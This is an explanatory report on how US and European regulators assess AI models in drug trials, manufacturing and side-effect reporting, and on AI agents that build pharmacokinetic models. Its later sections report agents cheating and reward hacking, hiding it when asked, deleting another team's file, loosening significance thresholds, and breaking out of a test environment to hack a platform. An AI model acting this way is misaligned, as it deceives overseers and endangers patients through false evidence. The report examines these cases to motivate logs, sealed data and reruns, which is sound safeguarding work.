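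The FDA wants companies to monitor their models' performance continually, with more oversight for riskier models. The plan should state the performance measures, how often staff will check them, and which results will trigger a retest. The agency gives no numbers for any of these.

Suppose Drug B's manufacturer prepares 100 underfilled vials each week and runs them past the camera, which normally catches 98% of such vials. The company decides to retest the model if the camera misses six or more. If the detection rate stayed at 98%, this would happen by chance about once in 65 weeks. If the rate fell to 90%, each weekly check would have a 94% chance of triggering a retest. If it fell only to 95%, the chance would be 38%, so the problem would typically take two or three weeks to detect. Retesting after fewer misses would catch the problem sooner but cause more false alarms.

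The manufacturer also has to assess changes it makes deliberately, including changes to the factory. If it switches to darker glass, it assesses the effect on the model through the change management system it already uses for equipment and ingredients. The FDA suggests judging the effect by the model's risk and by how much its performance has changed. Depending on the result, the manufacturer may have to repeat parts of the credibility assessment plan, including retraining and retesting the model.

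Manufacturers should also report to the FDA any change that affects the model's performance, under the existing rules for changes to approved drugs. Those rules require anything from advance approval to a mention in an annual report, depending on how the change affects the model's performance and the product's quality. A change that makes an inspection camera miss more underfilled vials would therefore need more scrutiny than one that only makes it run faster.

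The manufacturer keeps the detailed maintenance plan at the factory as part of its quality system, and the FDA can review it there. If a model is specific to one product or process, the marketing application includes a summary of the plan.

#### Agreeing on changes in advance

For companies that don't want to wait for the FDA every time they retrain a model, the agency points to ICH guideline Q12, which already covers other manufacturing changes. Under Q12, a company proposes a list of "established conditions", the elements of a process that it can't change without notifying the regulator. It can also submit a plan for managing future changes to them. The FDA can then comment before any change happens, including on which changes the company may make without submitting them first.

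For Drug B, the established conditions might include the camera's minimum detection rate but not the model's individual weights. The plan could allow the manufacturer to retrain the model for a new type of glass, provided that the new version catches at least 98% of underfilled vials in a fresh test of a stated size. The manufacturer and the regulator would then have agreed on the standard before seeing the results. But the plan would cover only foreseen changes. If the manufacturer replaced the camera with an X-ray system, it would probably have to start again.

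The FDA uses a similar idea, called a predetermined change control plan, for medical devices that contain AI. It issued final guidance on these plans in August 2025, according to Yoo's *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (2025).

The FDA's draft guidance on drugs does not forbid models that update themselves. The agency acknowledges that some models can adapt without human intervention, and tells sponsors to expect and evaluate such changes. European regulators have been more restrictive in clinical trials and in manufacturing.

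### Frozen models in European trials

For pivotal trials, the late-stage trials that provide the main evidence of a drug's benefit, the EMA requires models to be frozen, or locked, before anyone analyses the results. This means that all their parameters have their final values. The same rule applies to the steps that prepare the data for the model.

The sponsor must describe the models and data preparation in the statistical analysis plan before the database is locked and the trial is unblinded. After the lock, nobody may alter the trial data, and at unblinding, statisticians learn who received the drug. If the sponsor makes an unplanned change after unblinding, the EMA treats the analysis as post hoc and won't accept it as confirmation that the drug works. This prevents sponsors from picking favourable models, which MSD warned about in the PROCOVA case.

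The EMA also rejects incremental learning during a pivotal trial, where a model keeps updating as new data arrive. Any other modification requires contacting the regulator to amend the analysis plan. A change to the model can distort results even while everyone is still blinded. Suppose a model that reads liver biopsies learns from each new slide, and by the end of the trial it grades scarring half a stage lower than at the start. Patients on the drug and on placebo would both seem to improve between their first and last biopsies. The comparison between groups might still be valid, but the number of patients counted as successes would be wrong in both.

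For uses with high patient risk and high regulatory impact, the EMA requires a new evaluation of performance after any non-trivial change to the supporting software or hardware, even if the model's weights are frozen. It also wants monitoring for drift and a plan that covers how to suspend or withdraw the model.

If a drug's official instructions include using an AI model to choose the dose, updating the model after approval could amount to a new dosing recommendation. The EMA says companies should take special care to define which updates would change the approved dose or patient group, because regulators must evaluate those updates before they take effect. It also wants doctors to have a fallback treatment strategy in case the technology fails.

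The reflection paper has been final since September 2024. LexBlog's *EMA Adopts Reflection Paper on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) found it not significantly different from the 2023 draft, though the definition of a frozen model was new. According to the EMA's notes from a June meeting with industry (2026), regulators were still deciding the scope of more detailed guidance on AI in clinical development, which they aimed to finish in 2027. Industry representatives had listed adaptive AI among their questions, so the rule on incremental learning may come up again.

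### Annex 22 and the factory

The most important European text for manufacturing is the draft Annex 22 from PIC/S and the European Commission, which would become part of the EU's rules on good manufacturing practice (GMP). The comment period ended on 7 October 2025, according to NSF's *Revised EU- PIC/S GMP on Documentation, Computer Systems and AI* (2025).

The draft allows only static, deterministic models in critical applications, meaning those with a direct impact on patient safety, product quality or data integrity. A static model doesn't adapt during use, so a camera system that retrained itself every night wouldn't qualify. A deterministic model always gives the same output for the same input. A large language model with fixed weights is static, but it usually isn't deterministic, because it generates text partly at random. The draft explicitly rules out generative AI and language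 models for critical uses. Companies may use them for non-critical tasks if qualified staff are responsible for checking that the output is suitable.

Drug B's camera could meet both conditions, but its manufacturer would still have to document any change to the model, the system around it, the process or the physical objects that the model examines. A change to darker glass would clearly count. The manufacturer would then decide whether to retest, and would have to fully justify any decision not to. The FDA's draft has no such presumption in favour of retesting.

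PIC/S also wants companies to check regularly how the model is performing and whether incoming data still fall within the range they described at the start. The performance checks might reveal, for example, that a lamp above the filling line is fading. When the model's confidence is very low, the company should consider having it report "undecided" instead of giving an answer. A rising number of undecided vials could be an early sign of drift.

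If a company makes the same product for Europe and the United States in one factory, it would probably have to follow the stricter European rule. The rule could also spread to countries outside the EU through PIC/S.

The annex's wording may still change. Regulators received about 1,300 comments on it, according to the EMA's notes of a February meeting (2026). At that point they expected to publish the final version by the end of 2026. The EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026), from its data steering group's June meeting, give the date as early 2027.

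### Should models be free to keep learning?

The drug industry's main objection is that the draft annex bans types of technology instead of regulating each use according to its risk. IFPMA's *Artificial intelligence in pharmaceutical manufacturing* (2026), from the international association of research-based drug companies, calls the annex very prescriptive and restrictive. The association accepts that most current manufacturing models are locked. But it describes autonomous learning as a potential future strength of AI, and suggests regulators could control it through change plans with performance criteria agreed in advance.

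IFPMA is also reasonably concerned that regulators may hold digital systems to a higher standard than people. Human inspectors get tired, gain experience and pick up habits from colleagues, yet nobody requires their performance to stay the same after they qualify. One difference is that a bad update to a shared model can affect every production line at once, while an inspector's bad habit affects only the vials that person sees.

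Regulators have not yet settled on a response to industry's requests, which included permission to use generative AI in critical applications. In February they said they were listening but had no position. They also warned that very detailed rules might not be feasible, because much depends on context, and that companies would remain responsible for complying.

The EMA then held a workshop on Annex 22 on 30 June and 1 July. According to its announcement, *Good manufacturing practice*, the agency was still considering the consultation results and wanted expert advice on safeguards that might make adaptive and generative models acceptable. The agency asked how a company could validate a model that changes, and how the safeguards could stay effective after an update. It also asked whether some critical decisions are unsuitable for these models whatever the safeguards. The EMA's *Draft agenda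 Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) assigned the topic of adaptive models to a speaker from EFPIA, the European drug industry federation.

A company can still improve a frozen model by collecting new images, retraining a copy away from the production line, testing it, and installing it as a new frozen version. Each update causes delay and requires a fresh set of test data. Drug B's manufacturer can fill another few hundred test vials quite cheaply. Drug A's sponsor, however, might need another 2,500 closely monitored participants, so freezing its model could mean no improvement during the trial.

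A model that updates itself without a test between versions creates a harder problem, because the last test results describe a version that is no longer in use. Small changes can also add up. Suppose a self-updating camera lowers the minimum fill volume it accepts by 0.005 millilitres each night. Comparing each version with the previous one would reveal almost nothing, but after 100 nights the camera would accept vials containing half a millilitre less. The manufacturer would have to compare every version with the original standard, using vials of known volume, and go back to an earlier version if the new one failed. The system would then be close to a series of frozen models, each used only briefly, and there would be less reason to ban it.

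Drapeau (2026), in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, thinks the draft's ban may not survive, but that removing it might make little practical difference because language models would still fit the draft's other requirements badly. A company can't prove that its test data are independent if it doesn't know what the model trained on, and the probabilities a language model assigns to its words don't measure whether a statement is true.

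### AI in side-effect reporting

After a drug goes on sale, companies must keep collecting and assessing reports of side effects, which is called pharmacovigilance. The EMA is more flexible here about models that keep learning during use. Its reflection paper allows this incremental learning in software that classifies reports, scores their severity or looks for signals, which are patterns that may point to a new risk. The company must still validate and monitor the model and document its performance.

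The EMA doesn't explain why it treats this area differently. This may be because the language of the reports changes as new drugs and new patients appear, trained staff produce a steady supply of corrected examples, and any report the model misclassifies stays on file, so someone can find the mistake later.

A change in the model can look like a change in the drug's safety. Suppose a company receives 100 reports of serious side effects from a medicine each month. The old version of the model recognises 80 of them as serious, and an updated version recognises 92. The monthly count of serious reports rises by 15%, although the drug is as safe as before. An update that made the model miss more serious reports could hide a real increase. To compare months fairly, the company needs to run the older reports through the new version too.

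Staff also need to check reports that the model marks "not serious". The EMA suggests routinely taking samples for people to classify by hand, but the samples have to be large. If one in 200 of the reports marked "not serious" is in fact serious, staff who reread 200 of them have a 37% chance of finding no mistakes. If they reread 600, the chance is about 5%.

Companies usually keep their pharmacovigilance procedures on file, so regulators may see none of this work until an inspection. If the model is locked, an inspector can examine the version the company tested. If the model has updated itself every week for two years, the inspector will need a record of which version handled each report, and the test results for that version. Without that record, it may be impossible to work out why the software missed a death or how many similar reports it missed.

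The EMA is preparing question-and-answer guidance on AI in pharmacovigilance, which it can extend as new cases arise. It plans a public consultation in the second quarter of 2027. Regulators and companies rated human oversight as the most critical topic in early survey results. Industry representatives want the guidance to explain what inspectors will expect. Until it does, companies that retrain their AI models have to decide for themselves which records to keep.

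## When an AI agent does the analysis

An agent is an AI system that plans and carries out multi-step tasks with little human direction. Suppose a sponsor gives an agent trial data on a new antibiotic and asks what dose to give people with kidney disease. The agent deletes records that look wrong, chooses a population pharmacokinetic model, writes and runs the code, looks at the residuals, revises the model several times and drafts the report.

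The regulator then receives evidence that looks conventional, consisting of a few equations, some parameter estimates and a final program. The program gives the same answer every time, and a reviewer could rerun it without any AI. Unlike Drug A's model, which calculates each participant's risk, the language model inside this agent doesn't calculate anyone's dose.

A human pharmacometrician might try a dozen models over a few weeks, while an AI agent can try hundreds in an afternoon. A reviewer can ask either one why it excluded a patient, but the reason the agent generates may not be what led it to do so.

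### Agents that build pharmacokinetic models

Early studies tested small parts of an analysis. *Pharmacometrics in the Age of Large Language Models* describes one in which Cha and colleagues gave four language models output files from NONMEM, a standard program for fitting population models. GPT-4o extracted every parameter correctly and Claude 3.5 extracted 90%. GPT-4o also wrote working code to simulate a simple drug model but did worse on a more complex one. Those language models are now old, and reading a number from a file is much easier than deciding which population model to fit.

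*PKGPT* (Kwack, Kong and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent on most of the job. The agent uses Gemini 3.0 Flash, a fast and cheap Google language model, to write NONMEM code, run it, read the results and revise the model. It also looks for covariates, patient characteristics that explain why drug levels differ. The researchers ran the agent three times on each of three public datasets and compared its best run with a model that a human expert had built independently.

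| Drug | Human expert | Agent's best run | Agent's other two runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warfarin (32 people) | Included body weight and a delay in absorption | Similar clearance, but neither of those features | Much worse fit, numerically unstable |
| Theophylline (12 people) | Volume 0.465 L/kg | Similar clearance, volume 1.29 L/kg | One with similar clearance, one about 60 times too high |
| Tobramycin | Two compartments, the second of 13.2 L; included kidney function and weight | Two compartments, the second of 149 L; neither covariate | One compartment |

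A run took 20 to 40 minutes, while an expert needs days or weeks. In the best runs, clearance was close to the expert's estimate for all three drugs, so those models would predict average exposure fairly well. They would be much less useful for adjusting the dose to the patient. The agent left kidney function out of the tobramycin model, even though the kidneys remove the drug, because it didn't improve the fit enough to pass a statistical threshold, whereas the expert could also draw on known pharmacology.

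The agent's tobramycin model fitted the data better than the expert's, but its second volume was not physiologically plausible. Tobramycin stays mostly in the fluid outside cells, so the volume should be about 10 to 15 litres. A sponsor that ranked the two models by fit would have picked the wrong one. The agent's own quality score didn't reveal the problem because it didn't include the plausibility of volumes.

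In *APOD*, Ferrara, Soucail and colleagues (2026) got better results from a different agent with a stronger language model, Claude Opus 4.5. They simulated ten datasets of drug levels and five of tumour growth, so they knew which equations were correct. In ten runs on each dataset, the agent found the right structure 96% of the time, compared with 92% for an established tool that searches a library of ready-made models. The library tool did slightly better on drug levels (98% against 94%) but failed every time on one type of tumour growth. The agent's median run took 4 minutes, compared with 57 for the library tool, and cost 25 cents in language-model fees.

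Both tools were worse at identifying which parameters vary between patients. The agent identified them correctly in 70% of runs and the library tool in 68%. For one simulated oral drug, the agent found the right structure all ten times but the right pattern of variation only once. This pattern determines how wide a range of drug levels the model predicts, and patients at the top of that range are most at risk of toxicity.

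Ferrara and colleagues also tested the agent on data from real patients receiving a radioactive cancer treatment that can lower platelet counts. The agent built a model from 44 patients' data. The researchers then used the model and measurements from the first treatment cycle to predict how low the counts of 19 later patients would fall. All 19 true values were within the 90% prediction intervals. The model flagged 11 of the 12 patients who developed a low count, and gave false alarms for two of the other seven. These results are encouraging, but all the patients came from one hospital and few had severe toxicity.

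The two studies' results may differ partly because their tasks did. Ferrara and colleagues' agent ignores covariates, which the other agent handled badly. Newer language models would probably do better on both tests, but a high score for finding equations is weak evidence that an agent would remember to account for kidney function.

### Trial tables and medical records

There seem to be fewer tests of agents in trial statistics. *Bridging Probabilistic LLMs and Deterministic Statistical Validation* (Lu, Zheng and Han, 2026) describes a system that checks the tables in a trial report against each other. One table might count "participants who discontinued" and another "subjects who withdrew early". The system uses AI cautiously. A language model can be used to recognise that the two labels mean the same thing, but ordinary programs do the arithmetic and check whether the numbers agree. When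 labels varied, adding the language model raised the share of matches the system found from 59% to 99%.

Studies based on medical records leave more room for mistakes. *ProCARE* (2026) explains that code for such studies has to preserve the links between tables, the unit of analysis, the timing of events and the clinical role of each variable. Suppose a patient has a heart attack in March and starts taking a drug in May. A program that counts every heart attack that year will attribute this one to the drug without producing an error message.

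### The seven steps applied to an agent

The FDA defines AI as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for human-defined objectives, which is broad enough to include agents. The EMA and FDA's joint principles cover systems that analyse evidence as well as those that generate it. Suppose the antibiotic's sponsor therefore applies the FDA's seven steps to PKGPT.

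Step 1 is easy. The question is which dose gives people with kidney disease about the same exposure as other patients.

Step 2 is harder because the context of use is open-ended. Drug B's camera has one narrow task, but PKGPT chooses the number of compartments, the covariates and how the model describes random variation. A more general agent might also exclude patients or switch to a different method. Nobody can design a test for a task as broad as "analyse the data", but the sponsor could set rules for the agent, such as letting it choose between one, two and three compartments, forbidding it to delete data and requiring it to include kidney function. Each rule makes the agent easier to test but gives it less freedom to find a better model.

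In step 3, the consequence rating is high if an overdose could seriously harm patients. The agent's influence is lower if the sponsor has also measured drug levels in people with kidney disease, or if an expert has built a separate model.

In step 4, the sponsor can't fully describe Gemini's training data, so the agent's test results may partly reflect recall. Warfarin and theophylline are classic teaching examples, so Gemini has probably seen published models of both. Ferrara and colleagues tried to discourage recall by leaving drug names out of their prompts, but most of the correct equations were still textbook ones. A sponsor would do better to test the agent on unpublished datasets from its own earlier drugs, and it would need many of them. Even if an agent succeeded on all three datasets in a test, its true success rate could be as low as 37%, because an agent with that rate would still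 pass all three about 5% of the time (0.37³).

Step 5 has to account for output that varies between runs. The FDA suggests repeatability studies as one way to measure uncertainty, which for a camera means photographing the same vial again and for PKGPT means repeating the whole analysis. PKGPT's three runs on tobramycin did not all produce the same number of compartments. Kwack and colleagues note that setting the language model's randomness to zero doesn't guarantee identical output, because tiny rounding differences arise when many processors work in parallel. The sponsor should therefore specify in the plan how many runs it will do and how it will combine them. For example, it might accept a structure only if at least four of five runs produce it.

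In step 6, the sponsor reports deviations from the plan, but an agent constantly changes its approach as it works. The plan therefore has to separate permitted revisions, such as adding a second compartment to the model, from deviations, such as dropping a patient from the analysis. Otherwise the report will either list hundreds of trivial changes or leave out an important one.

A sponsor's decision in step 7 that the agent is adequate covers only the version the sponsor tested, and suppliers update their language models. Ferrara and colleagues avoided this problem by using a dated snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5, whose weights don't change. But if a supplier withdraws a snapshot, a reviewer might be unable to repeat the work. A replacement can perform very differently. When the researchers put GPT-5.6 Sol in the same agent, the success rate fell from 96% to 67%. A sponsor could keep its own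 copy of a model with downloadable weights, but the best such model in the comparison scored 72%.

The sponsor could also apply the steps to the finished pharmacokinetic model instead of the agent. The model is a familiar type of evidence, which the sponsor could assess under M15. This is much simpler, and it is reasonable if a reviewer can judge the model without knowing how the agent produced it.

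### Is writing code an operational use?

A sponsor might even argue that the FDA's draft guidance doesn't apply, because the guidance exempts operational uses that don't affect the reliability of study results. The sponsor would reason that the agent only wrote code, and the code produced the results.

The argument fails if the agent also made the scientific choices. An agent that chooses a one-compartment model when the drug needs two compartments will change the predicted peak levels, which affects the reliability of the results. The argument is stronger if a statistician has specified every step, the agent only translates the specification into code, and a second programmer checks it. A coding mistake could still change the results, but the sponsor would have the same protection as with a human programmer. The FDA hasn't said whether it would accept this reasoning. For models within the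 draft's scope, the agency asks how the sponsor verified the code, including how it checked that user-written code is free of errors and that calculations are accurate.

Drafting can also mislead, although it looks safer. In *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026), researchers told two coding agents to choose, from several defensible analyses of social science data, the result that best matched a hypothesis. Each agent did 20 runs. The estimates barely moved: the share that were significantly negative rose from 19% to 26% for one agent and from 23% to 25% for the other, which could be due to chance. But the first agent's verdicts changed. In one run, it loosened the usual significance threshold to use a result with a p-value of 0.10. A reviewer who read only that conclusion would be misled, even if the calculations were sound. Drafting should therefore count as operational only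 if someone checks the text against the numbers.

### The problem of many attempts

A correct program can still give a misleading result if the agent chose it after trying many others. A test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of finding an effect that doesn't exist. If an analyst runs 20 independent tests and there is no real effect in any of them, the chance of at least one false positive is:

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64, or 64%

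With 1,000 tests, the analyst should expect about 50 false positives. The smallest p-value will typically be around 0.0007, which looks like strong evidence to anyone who doesn't know about the other 999 tests.

Different analyses of the same trial overlap, so the true chance is lower than this for a given number of attempts. But the number of attempts can be very large. An agent with three ways to handle missing visits, four rules for excluding patients, five definitions of a response and ten subgroups has 600 possible analyses, and it might be able to defend any of them. At 25 cents each, 1,000 runs of Ferrara and colleagues' agent would cost only $250.

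Model building has the same problem. PKGPT adds a covariate if it improves the fit by more than 3.84 points, roughly a test at the 5% level. It later keeps the covariate only if removing it would worsen the fit by more than 6.63 points, roughly a 1% test. If a sponsor gave it 20 irrelevant patient characteristics to test, at least one would pass the first test about 64% of the time and the second about 18%. The drug's label might then include a dose adjustment for a characteristic that makes no difference.

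Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, gave four agents simulated data with no real effects and asked each for a compelling finding. The agents reported a significant result in 54% to 98% of cases, depending on the agent, when the correct rate was 5%. Some tried to correct for the number of tests they had run, but this didn't solve the problem because they had also chosen which tests to run by looking at the data.

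That request was very likely to produce false positives, and a careful statistician wouldn't word it that way. But an agent can cause the same problem without a bad instruction if it tries a few models and keeps the one with the clearest result. The social science agents hardly changed their estimates even when researchers told them to favour a hypothesis, so behaviour evidently varies with the agent, the task and the wording. A sponsor therefore can't assume that its own agent will be as restrained.

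### Plans, logs, sealed data and reruns

The simplest remedy is to specify the analysis before the agent sees any results. Statisticians already do this for the main result of a pivotal trial, so an agent that follows their plan gets only one attempt. Gunsilius and colleagues object that a complete plan removes the flexibility that makes agents useful. Their objection is fair for exploratory research, but regulators deliberately restrict this flexibility in pivotal trials.

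Choosing a pharmacokinetic model usually involves some exploration, but a plan can still fix the candidate models, the criteria for choosing between them, the number of runs and the exact prompt. The prompt matters because a sponsor who dislikes the first answer and rewords the request is making another attempt, even if each run follows the plan's other rules.

The sponsor should also keep a complete log of prompts, data, software versions and code, including those for abandoned attempts. PKGPT already saves the code and output of every iteration. The log needs to be complete because the usual corrections for multiple testing depend on the number of tests. Suppose a sponsor believes its agent ran 20 tests and divides the 5% threshold by 20, giving 0.25% for each. If the agent in fact ran 200 independent tests, the chance of at least one false positive is 39%.

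The computer system that runs the agent should create the log, because the agent's own account may be wrong. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that all five models cheated when the UK's AI Security Institute tested them on cybersecurity tasks, and that most did not admit it when asked.

Test data also need stronger protection, because developers can promise not to look at a file, but an agent may search every folder it can open. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) describes how a group of OpenAI agents broke out of their test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Sponsors should therefore keep sealed data on a system the agent can't reach, and have someone else run the final model on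 the data once.

Rerunning the finished code shows that the sponsor reported its output correctly, but not whether the agent picked that code because it gave a good result. To find out, someone has to rerun the agent. Gunsilius and colleagues propose doing this on many random subsamples of the data. They first run the agent's chosen analysis on each subsample and separate those where its p-value is at least as low as the original from the rest. They then restart the agent on subsamples from both groups and count how often it chooses the same analysis. The corrected p-value is:

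corrected p = p × (chance of choosing the analysis when it looks favourable / overall chance of choosing it)

Suppose the original p-value is 0.04, and the agent chooses the same analysis in 60% of the favourable subsamples but only 20% of the others. The overall chance of choosing it is 0.04 × 60% + 0.96 × 20%, or 21.6%. The corrected p-value is 0.04 × 60/21.6, or about 0.11, so the result is no longer significant. In simulations, the correction reduced the false positive rate to nearly 5%.

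The method assumes that the agent accurately describes the analysis it chose, which seems optimistic given the UK results. A sponsor could have a person check the descriptions against the code. The method also assumes that nobody changed the prompt after seeing the data. It would be hard to use on a small trial, because the subsamples should be much smaller than the full dataset.

Rerunning the analysis won't reveal a mistake that the agent makes every time. GPT-5.6 Sol failed to find the right equations in any of its ten runs on three of Ferrara and colleagues' 15 datasets, so a majority vote would not have helped on those three. A better check would be for an independent team to repeat the analysis from the written plan, with a different language model or none.

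### Evidence that agents cheat

The many-attempts problem can arise even if an agent follows its instructions. Agents also sometimes cheat, for instance by exploiting a flaw in the scoring of their work, which researchers call reward hacking. An agent told to make a model pass a visual predictive check might delete data from patients who don't fit the model, without disclosing it.

The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models and averages results from 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the highest rate was 62.8%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one scenario Faisal describes, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a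 large file that another team was still using.

The choice of model matters, but even the lowest rate, 0.8%, isn't negligible for a sponsor that uses an agent often. If that rate applied to the sponsor's work, the chance of at least one case of cheating in 100 runs would be about 55%.

Cheating can also spread between agents that work together. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one test was faulty, so they could pass it only by breaking the rules. In the first experiment, 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams that shared a record of past work, 94% cheated after seeing that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat.

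A sponsor might use one agent to clean the data, another to build the model and a third to review the work. Vaid's results suggest that the reviewer may not be enough to prevent cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of 172 agents still cheated after seeing a cheat in the shared record. It may be safer to keep rejected work where human reviewers can read it and other agents can't. Warnings from honest agents also reduced cheating. With one cheater in the team, 61 of 80 agents cheated when there was no warning, 12 cheated after one warning, and 2 cheated after two.

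The wording of the instructions also had a large effect. When Vaid told agents working alone that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated. Among team agents that saw an empty record and were not told this, 4 of 68 cheated. This is awkward for sponsors, because a good analysis plan also states which results will count as a pass. Sponsors could give those criteria to the people who judge the final model and tell the agent only what it needs to do its work.

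Neither Gray Swan nor Vaid tested drug submissions. A population model has no simple test that an agent can pass by typing in the expected answer, and regulatory work usually gets more human scrutiny than a programming exercise. Models also differed greatly in Vaid's experiments. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. These results give good reason to watch for cheating in drug analyses, but they don't show how common it would be.

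### Can reviewers just check the code?

There is a good case against treating agents differently from human analysts. A deterministic program gives the same result whether a person or an agent wrote it. Reviewers can read it, run it on simulated data with a known answer, and compare it with a program that someone else wrote from the same plan. They have never required a submission to document everything a human pharmacometrician learned in training. People also try many models, forget some of them, and benefit professionally from positive results. A sponsor can log everything an agent does and rerun it from the beginning, which isn't possible with a person.

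Agents could also make checking faster. Lu and colleagues' system can compare tables throughout a trial report, which people still do largely by hand and can get wrong by missing discrepancies. If a second agent can rebuild a pharmacokinetic model in half an hour, a sponsor could test many more of the model's assumptions. Regulators could do the same with the data and scripts they receive.

This argument is convincing for mistakes inside the program, but weaker for decisions made before it runs. If an agent deletes 12 patients during data cleaning, the code may still analyse the rest correctly. A reviewer needs the original data and a list of every exclusion to notice the problem. PKGPT's tobramycin model didn't have an obvious coding error either. Someone had to know where the drug goes in the body to see that a volume of 149 litres was implausible.

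Checks that are easy to run also have to be independent. Suppose a plan contains an ambiguous rule that each programmer has a 5% chance of misreading. Two people working separately will both misread it about 1 time in 400. Two copies of the same language model may both misread it as often as 1 time in 20, and the check will miss the error because their programs will agree.

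## Whether the standards hold under competitive pressure

Independent checks take time, and delays are expensive for drug companies. Patents usually expire on a fixed date, so each extra month in development means one month less of sales without generic competition. Smith, DiMasi and Getz (2024) estimate in *New Estimates on the Cost of a Delay Day in Drug Development* that each day of delay costs an average of about $500,000 in lost sales, plus about $40,000 in trial costs. A month's delay therefore costs about $16 million on average, and far more for a best-selling drug.

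Some drug companies also pay for faster review. The FDA gives some companies that develop drugs for neglected or rare childhood diseases a priority review voucher, which cuts its target for reviewing another drug from ten months to six. Companies can sell these vouchers, and buyers have commonly paid $100 million or more, or at least $25 million for each month cut from the target.

Suppose Drug A's sponsor would need six extra months to recruit the 2,500 monitored participants required to test its model properly. At the average rate, that delay would cost almost $100 million. Even an honest team would look hard for reasons why a smaller test was enough.

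Companies report large time savings from AI, but the figures come from them and their suppliers. Anthropic, which worked with Novo Nordisk, reported in 2025 that the time to draft a clinical study report fell from more than ten weeks to ten minutes. That presumably leaves out the time people spend checking the draft. McKinsey, which built a similar tool with Merck, reported the same year that a first draft took 80 hours instead of 180. Faster writing saves weeks in a process that takes years, so a sponsor gains much more if a model lets it shrink a trial or skip a study.

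The FDA also wants to appear fast. In April 2026 Marty Makary, then its commissioner, said a new AI tool would take two months off every drug review, according to MedPage Today (2026). He also promoted his own voucher programme, which aims for decisions within one or two months and had produced seven decisions by then. The FDA says companies can save 6 to 12 months before a first human trial by submitting only the manufacturing data needed at that stage. That saving doesn't involve AI, but it is part of the same campaign to keep the United States ahead in drug development.

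### The argument that standards will erode

Standards could fall without any fraud. One sponsor might test its model a little less than the guidance suggests, and a busy reviewer might accept the shortfall because the drug looks good. The next sponsor could then cite that decision and test even less. The argument that this will happen depends on several premises, some stronger than others.

Competition could weaken the standards because the guidance isn't binding. A sponsor that never writes a credibility plan breaks no rule and may file before a rival that does. The sponsor still needs approval, and the FDA does reject weak models. That deterrent is much stronger when the model supports the main evidence of benefit, because the company could lose the drug if the model is rejected. On a supporting question, such as drug interactions, a sponsor risks little by trying a weak model first. The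 FDA approved acoramidis even though it had rejected the drug's interaction model.

Sponsors also rate the risk of their own models and decide whether a use is merely operational, which would put it outside the FDA's draft guidance. If a sponsor doesn't mention a model, reviewers can't question it. The law offers some protection because knowingly making a false statement to the US government is a crime. Since 1991, the FDA has also had a policy of suspending its review of a company's applications if it finds a pattern of false data.

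The FDA does not always impose these penalties, even when the data are false. In 2019 it announced that AveXis, a subsidiary of Novartis, had submitted manipulated data from mouse tests of its gene therapy Zolgensma. The agency said the company had known about the problem before approval but reported it only afterwards. The FDA still considered the human evidence sound, left the product on the market, and closed the case in 2020 without a penalty. Sponsors of AI models will more often do something less clear-cut, such as rating a model "medium" when "high" would be fairer. If an AI agent deletes awkward records and nobody at the company notices, it is hard to show that anyone knowingly lied.

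Another premise is that there are too few reviewers for the work. Submissions that use AI have multiplied, and an agent can now produce an analysis in less time than a person needs to read it. Companies' concern for their reputations partly makes up for this shortage. A large company that expects to file 20 applications over the next decade has good reason not to mislead the people who will review them. A start-up with one drug and enough cash for a year has less to lose, because it may never file another application if this one fails.

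Countries also compete for clinical trials. In Australia, most first human trials can begin once an ethics committee approves them and the sponsor notifies the regulator, which doesn't evaluate the data. China introduced a 30-working-day review for some innovative drugs in 2025. The FDA's *America Must Address Early Clinical Development* (2026) promotes a pilot programme to speed up applications for first human trials.

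This competition mostly affects where companies run early trials. A company can test its drug in Melbourne, but it can't sell it in the United States without FDA approval, and the American market is too valuable to give up. ICH guideline M15 also narrows the differences between regulators by giving them a shared assessment table and vocabulary, although each agency still decides whether it agrees with a rating. Europe's draft rules on AI in manufacturing are stricter than the FDA's, which would be surprising if regulators were simply lowering their standards to compete.

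The argument is therefore weakest for a large company that openly uses a model to support its main claim for a drug, and much stronger for small companies, supporting analyses and undisclosed uses.

### What deadlines did to drug reviews

The FDA has worked under time pressure before. In 1992 Congress allowed it to charge drug companies fees, and in return the agency agreed to finish most reviews by a deadline. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) compared drugs approved in the two months before their deadlines with drugs approved at other times. The near-deadline drugs had 5.5 times the odds of later leaving the market for safety reasons and 4.4 times the odds of later receiving a black-box warning, the FDA's most serious kind.

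Few drugs are ever withdrawn for safety, so the first estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.3 to 27.8. FDA staff disputed the result in the same journal and said the dataset contained errors. Carpenter and his co-authors corrected the data and defended their conclusion. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), a longer study by Carpenter and other colleagues, again found that approvals clustered just before deadlines and that drugs approved then had more safety problems afterwards.

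Even if the pattern is real, the deadline may not have caused it. Reviewers probably approve the easy drugs early and argue over the doubtful ones until the last moment, so the drugs approved near the deadline may have been riskier from the start.

*Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing et al., 2017) examined review speed and closeness to deadlines separately. It followed 222 drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010, of which 71 later had a safety withdrawal, a new boxed warning or an FDA safety communication. Drugs approved close to a deadline had these events at almost twice the rate of other drugs, while drugs reviewed in less than 200 days had them at about half the rate of those reviewed more slowly. The study couldn't rule out that the drugs reviewed quickly were better to begin with, but its results suggest that quick reviews aren't always careless.

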